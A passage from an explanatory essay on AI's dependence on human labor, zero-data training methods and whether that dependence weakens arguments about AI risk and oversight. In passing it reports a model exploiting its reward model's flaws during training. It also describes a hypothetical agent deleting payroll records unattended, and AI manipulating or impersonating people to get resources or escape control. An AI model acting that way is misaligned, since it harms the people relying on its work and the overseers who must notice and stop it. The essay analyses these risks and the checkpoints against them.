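This explains why R1-Zero could improve by training on its own answers. The grader added information that the model's output didn't contain, namely which answers were right. Model collapse is good evidence that a model needs an outside source of correction, but that source doesn't have to be a person. For a Go program it can be the rules of the game, and for a programming model it can be a Python interpreter that runs its code. For facts about a rare disease, it will usually have to be people who have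 studied the disease.

### What people still write

"Zero data" in the titles of such projects means that the developers left out one particular kind of data.

| System | What its developers left out | What people still provided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | The rules of Go and the learning algorithm |
| Constitutional AI | Human labels for harm | 16 principles, labels for helpfulness, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, pre-training text |
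| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked answers and human ratings | Questions, correct answers, the grading program, pre-training text |
| Absolute Zero | Training problems | Three types of problem, the rules for checking them, pre-training text |
| Explorer-Zero | Training tasks | The simulated apps, the rules for comparing their states, pre-training text |

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of this research, observes that recent methods generally remove one source of human design at a time. Removing each source separately doesn't prove that developers could remove all of them at once.

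The remaining human work can be substantial. Liu and colleagues note that AppWorld's creators reported five months of human effort on generating its data. But people can reuse such an environment many times, and Explorer-Zero's proposer could keep finding new tasks in it without anyone writing them. Companies are spending more on experts who write tasks and grading criteria, which suggests that for much professional work, nobody has yet built a checker that works without those experts.

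DeepSeek met this limit with R1. Guo and colleagues say that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. When they used a reward model to judge general answers, the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's flaws if training ran long. They therefore used that kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, and relied on human annotation for tasks without a reliable signal. The narrow version of the critique is more plausible for such tasks than for mathematics, because the standard the model learns is largely human judgment.

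### Whether this is the right test

Experiments with less human data are a good way to find out where a system's competence comes from. They are also relevant to autonomy as Russell and Norvig define it, which depends on learning from experience. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero was more autonomous than the earlier version of AlphaGo it beat.

A system trained on human data can still have operational autonomy. The older AlphaGo had studied thousands of human games, but nobody told either program where to play during the match. The 100–0 score shows that AlphaGo Zero was much stronger, but it isn't evidence about whether either program could play without human help. Evaluators can show that a finished system runs alone by removing live human help, without retraining it on less human data.

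Training an AI system without human labels doesn't guarantee that it can operate without human help either. Suppose a company trained a shopping app entirely on tasks the app had set for itself, but the app failed at most checkouts and call center workers completed those orders. The company could truthfully advertise that no human had labeled its training data, even though most purchases still depended on human workers.

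The experiments are more useful for predicting what would happen if people stopped producing data. Models for programming and formal mathematics might keep improving for some time, because software can check their work. Progress would probably slow sooner in fields where only an expert can recognize a good answer. The results may also help show who deserves credit for a model's abilities. If most of those abilities come from pre-training, the people who wrote the books, code and web pages it was trained on have a claim to some of the credit, along with the labelers.

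## Whether dependence on people weakens arguments about AI risk

The people who wrote, labeled and rated a model's training data may deserve credit for what it can do, but those abilities could still cause harm. Many researchers warn that people could lose control of powerful AI systems. Some think this could lead to human extinction, which they call an existential risk. Critics who emphasize AI's dependence on people argue that such warnings draw attention away from exploited workers, that machines can't escape the people who maintain them, and that calling a machine autonomous lets its maker avoid blame.

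### Attention and fact

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors on the paper objected within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But their own list of pressing dangers, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, starts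 with "worker exploitation and massive data theft". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. The Future of Life Institute answered that it recognized present harms too, including AI's "adverse impact on labor".

The 2022 essay by Williams and colleagues claims that superintelligence is far from reality and that the idea of it distracts people from real risks. Either claim could be true without the other. A town council might neglect a polluted well because it is busy building flood defenses, whether or not a flood is coming.

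The word "distracts" hides this difference, because anyone who uses it has already judged how serious the danger is. Evidence of low pay shows that labelers need help, but it can't support that judgment. Evidence of what AI systems do unaided is more relevant, and agents that finish week-long programming tasks are much newer than either text. Those agents aren't superintelligent, but a system can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the pause letter cited, argued that AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

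Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the larger third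 experiment.

This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms. But the experiments measured opinions after a single reading, and the harms Hoes and Gilardi discuss, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, are probably more familiar to the public than the pay of data workers. Ordinary readers also don't decide what governments and foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding and regulators' attention. Some organizations feared it would. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a letter asking the US government's AI Safety Institute not to let emerging concerns overshadow well-known harms.

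Publication counts give some evidence about whether institutions' work on AI safety has displaced work on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 a year (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. Ethics research therefore didn't shrink as safety research grew, though these counts can't show how much it would have grown otherwise.

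The same data suggest that safety research isn't the main reason data workers get so little attention. Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about labor and data work. If all 2,182 safety papers had been ethics papers with the same mix of topics, they would have added about 30 more on labor. Williams and colleagues also complained that ethics researchers had focused mostly on removing bias from data. Most of the safety papers weren't about machines taking over, and only 28 dealt mainly with keeping AI under control, scheming by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

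Safety and ethics researchers also form largely separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations in their sample stayed within one field. The two groups could still compete for the same grants.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that some competition for legislation is unavoidable because governments can pass only so many laws. Limits on releasing models openly, they say, might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that some trade-offs may exist but find the distraction argument largely unsupported, noting that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes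 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is fair, though the paper isn't neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.

Some policies would serve both causes. Williams and colleagues expect that companies would spread harmful technology more slowly if they couldn't exploit workers, and people who fear losing control of AI might welcome that delay. Researchers could learn more about the trade-offs by checking whether funders that began paying for work on existential risk then spent less on labor conditions.

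### A stock exchange without people

Johnson and Verdicchio call it "sociotechnical blindness" to look only at an AI program and overlook the people who create it, maintain it and give its output meaning. They distinguish a trading program, which is lines of code, from a stock exchange, which also includes people and institutions. They compare scenarios in which AI gets rid of humanity to imagining that trading bots could run a stock exchange after everyone who wanted money, and every company that issued the shares, had gone.

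Richards and colleagues also argue that AI's physical upkeep depends on people, who mine metals, ship goods, build power plants and chip factories, and lay internet cables. In their view, a superintelligent AI would recognize this and try to preserve humanity, because it would need people much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

Dependence on people is a strong objection to the idea that today's AI could outlast humanity, but a weak one to the idea that it could do serious damage within hours. Suppose a faulty trading program places 200 bad orders a minute and loses $500 on each. In half an hour it loses $3 million. The program depends on investors, the companies whose shares it trades, and the electricians who keep the power on, but they all carry on as usual during that half hour and none of them prevents the loss.

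Upkeep gives people control only if they withdraw it, or switch the system off, before the damage is done. Let $d$ be the time it takes someone to notice a problem, $s$ the time it takes to stop the system, and $h$ the time the system needs to do the damage. People can prevent the damage only if

$$d + s < h$$

Withholding maintenance is a slow way to stop a computer, since a server may run for weeks without a technician. An off switch reduces $s$ to seconds, but somebody still has to notice the problem. If the payroll agent had started deleting records at 6:10 in the evening and finished at 6:30, a programmer who came back at eight the next morning would have been thirteen and a half hours too late.

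People can also keep a system running without directing or understanding it. A technician who replaces a failed disk in a data center usually doesn't know what the programs on it are doing, and the power company knows even less. People who do understand a system may still hesitate to shut it down when it goes wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that badly bounded AI "can go out of human control", and that switching it off will have worse consequences the more people depend on it. A hospital that relied on software to schedule every surgery might leave a faulty version running for weeks while it looked for a replacement.

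The comparison with oxygen-producing plants isn't very reassuring either. People need plants but still cut down forests, and dairy farmers depend on cows but still control them. An AI would also have to understand its needs well enough to protect the people who met them. Richards and colleagues warn that a flawed, less intelligent system could kill millions of people if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. They use the argument from dependence against the risk of extinction, where it is stronger.

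Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent AI could get resources by trading on financial markets, or by persuading and impersonating people. Richards and colleagues had considered manipulation and recommended fighting it as companies fight phishing, with training and software. That would help, but trained staff still fall for some phishing emails. If manipulation can work, people might maintain a machine against their own interests.

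AI is still a long way from doing without people permanently, so the upkeep argument is correct on this point. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that "self-sufficient" AI would need mines, factories, chip plants and robots to operate them, so that it could maintain itself and grow even if a plague killed every human. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. Richards and colleagues thought in 2023 that a fully automated economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future. They disagree about timing, but both treat dependence on human labor as a limit that AI would have to overcome.

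That limit gives people opportunities to intervene, which Richards and colleagues call checkpoints. For example, governments could refuse to let AI systems control weapons of mass destruction. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on checkpoints after a superintelligence existed, but they take earlier ones seriously and regard the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to use one. The letter and its critics were closer on this point than their argument suggested. The team behind "Stochastic Parrots" also wrote that the race to build larger systems "is not a preordained path". But a checkpoint protects people only if someone with the power to stop a project decides to stop it.

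### Who answers for an unattended machine

Timaite and Castelle worry that companies could escape liability if the law recognized AI agents as persons, a tactic they call "agency washing". They think the law is unlikely to do so soon. The Just Tech essay argues more broadly that treating autonomous systems as independent agents puts responsibility for harm in the wrong place.

That can happen, but a system's operational autonomy doesn't make it inevitable. If a factory leaves a boiler unattended overnight and it explodes, the owner can't escape blame by pointing out that nobody was at the controls, because leaving it unattended may be what the owner did wrong. Similarly, a company that lets an agent work on its payroll at night has chosen the agent, given it access and decided that it needs no supervision. Johnson and Verdicchio advise readers to "follow the humans", including those who invest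 in AI and those who decide when a system has been tested enough. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think vicarious liability, which can make employers answer for what their employees do, remains useful for AI agents, since an agent has no money to pay damages.

People may also be harder to mislead than the argument assumes. Timaite and Castelle cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. This suggests that people don't automatically excuse a company when its machine acts alone, though it doesn't show what a court would decide.

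Denying a machine's autonomy can misplace blame too. Just Tech gives the example of a Waymo that struck a child near a school. The remote assistant became involved only after the car had braked. Anyone who concluded that a hidden person was driving would blame a worker who had no part in the collision, when the questions should go to the company that designed the car and put it on the road.

Dependence on people can also hide a hazard. Suppose a company tells a regulator that a person approves everything its agent does, so the regulator doesn't ask how the agent behaves alone. If that person now approves actions out of habit, the agent is practically unsupervised. This worry is realistic because most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A customer who has read that machine autonomy is "a performance" could make a similar mistake by assuming that somebody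 must be watching an agent and giving it access to a bank account.

Timaite and Castelle favor licensing, in which a regulator permits a system to act within a limited domain. To set those limits sensibly, the regulator would have to know what the system does without human help. After an accident, investigators would need to find out who could have stepped in and who had decided that the system could run without them.

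### From an unattended night to independence

People who worry about AI risk can make the opposite mistake of treating AI's unattended work today as proof that it will soon do without people. If METR's time horizons kept growing at their recent rate, in about 20 months models would be finishing tasks that take a person a working year. But METR's tasks are done on computers that people power and repair, so success at them doesn't show that a robot could replace a burned-out power transformer. Improvements in AI's programming skills might speed up robotics, but that is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

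Swoboda and colleagues start from a definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than people in virtually every domain, and infer that it could probably get resources without human help. The inference is reasonable for a machine that fits the definition, but a coding agent's success at working overnight doesn't show that the agent is close to fitting it. Johnson and Verdicchio rightly complain that some people predict the outcome of a long process without examining the steps that would lead to it.

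Cotra's forecast is at least specific enough to check step by step. If a chip factory ran for a month with no human staff while robots did all the repairs, that would be strong evidence of progress toward self-sufficiency. A coding agent that ran for a month in a fully staffed data center would be impressive, but not as evidence of self-sufficiency.
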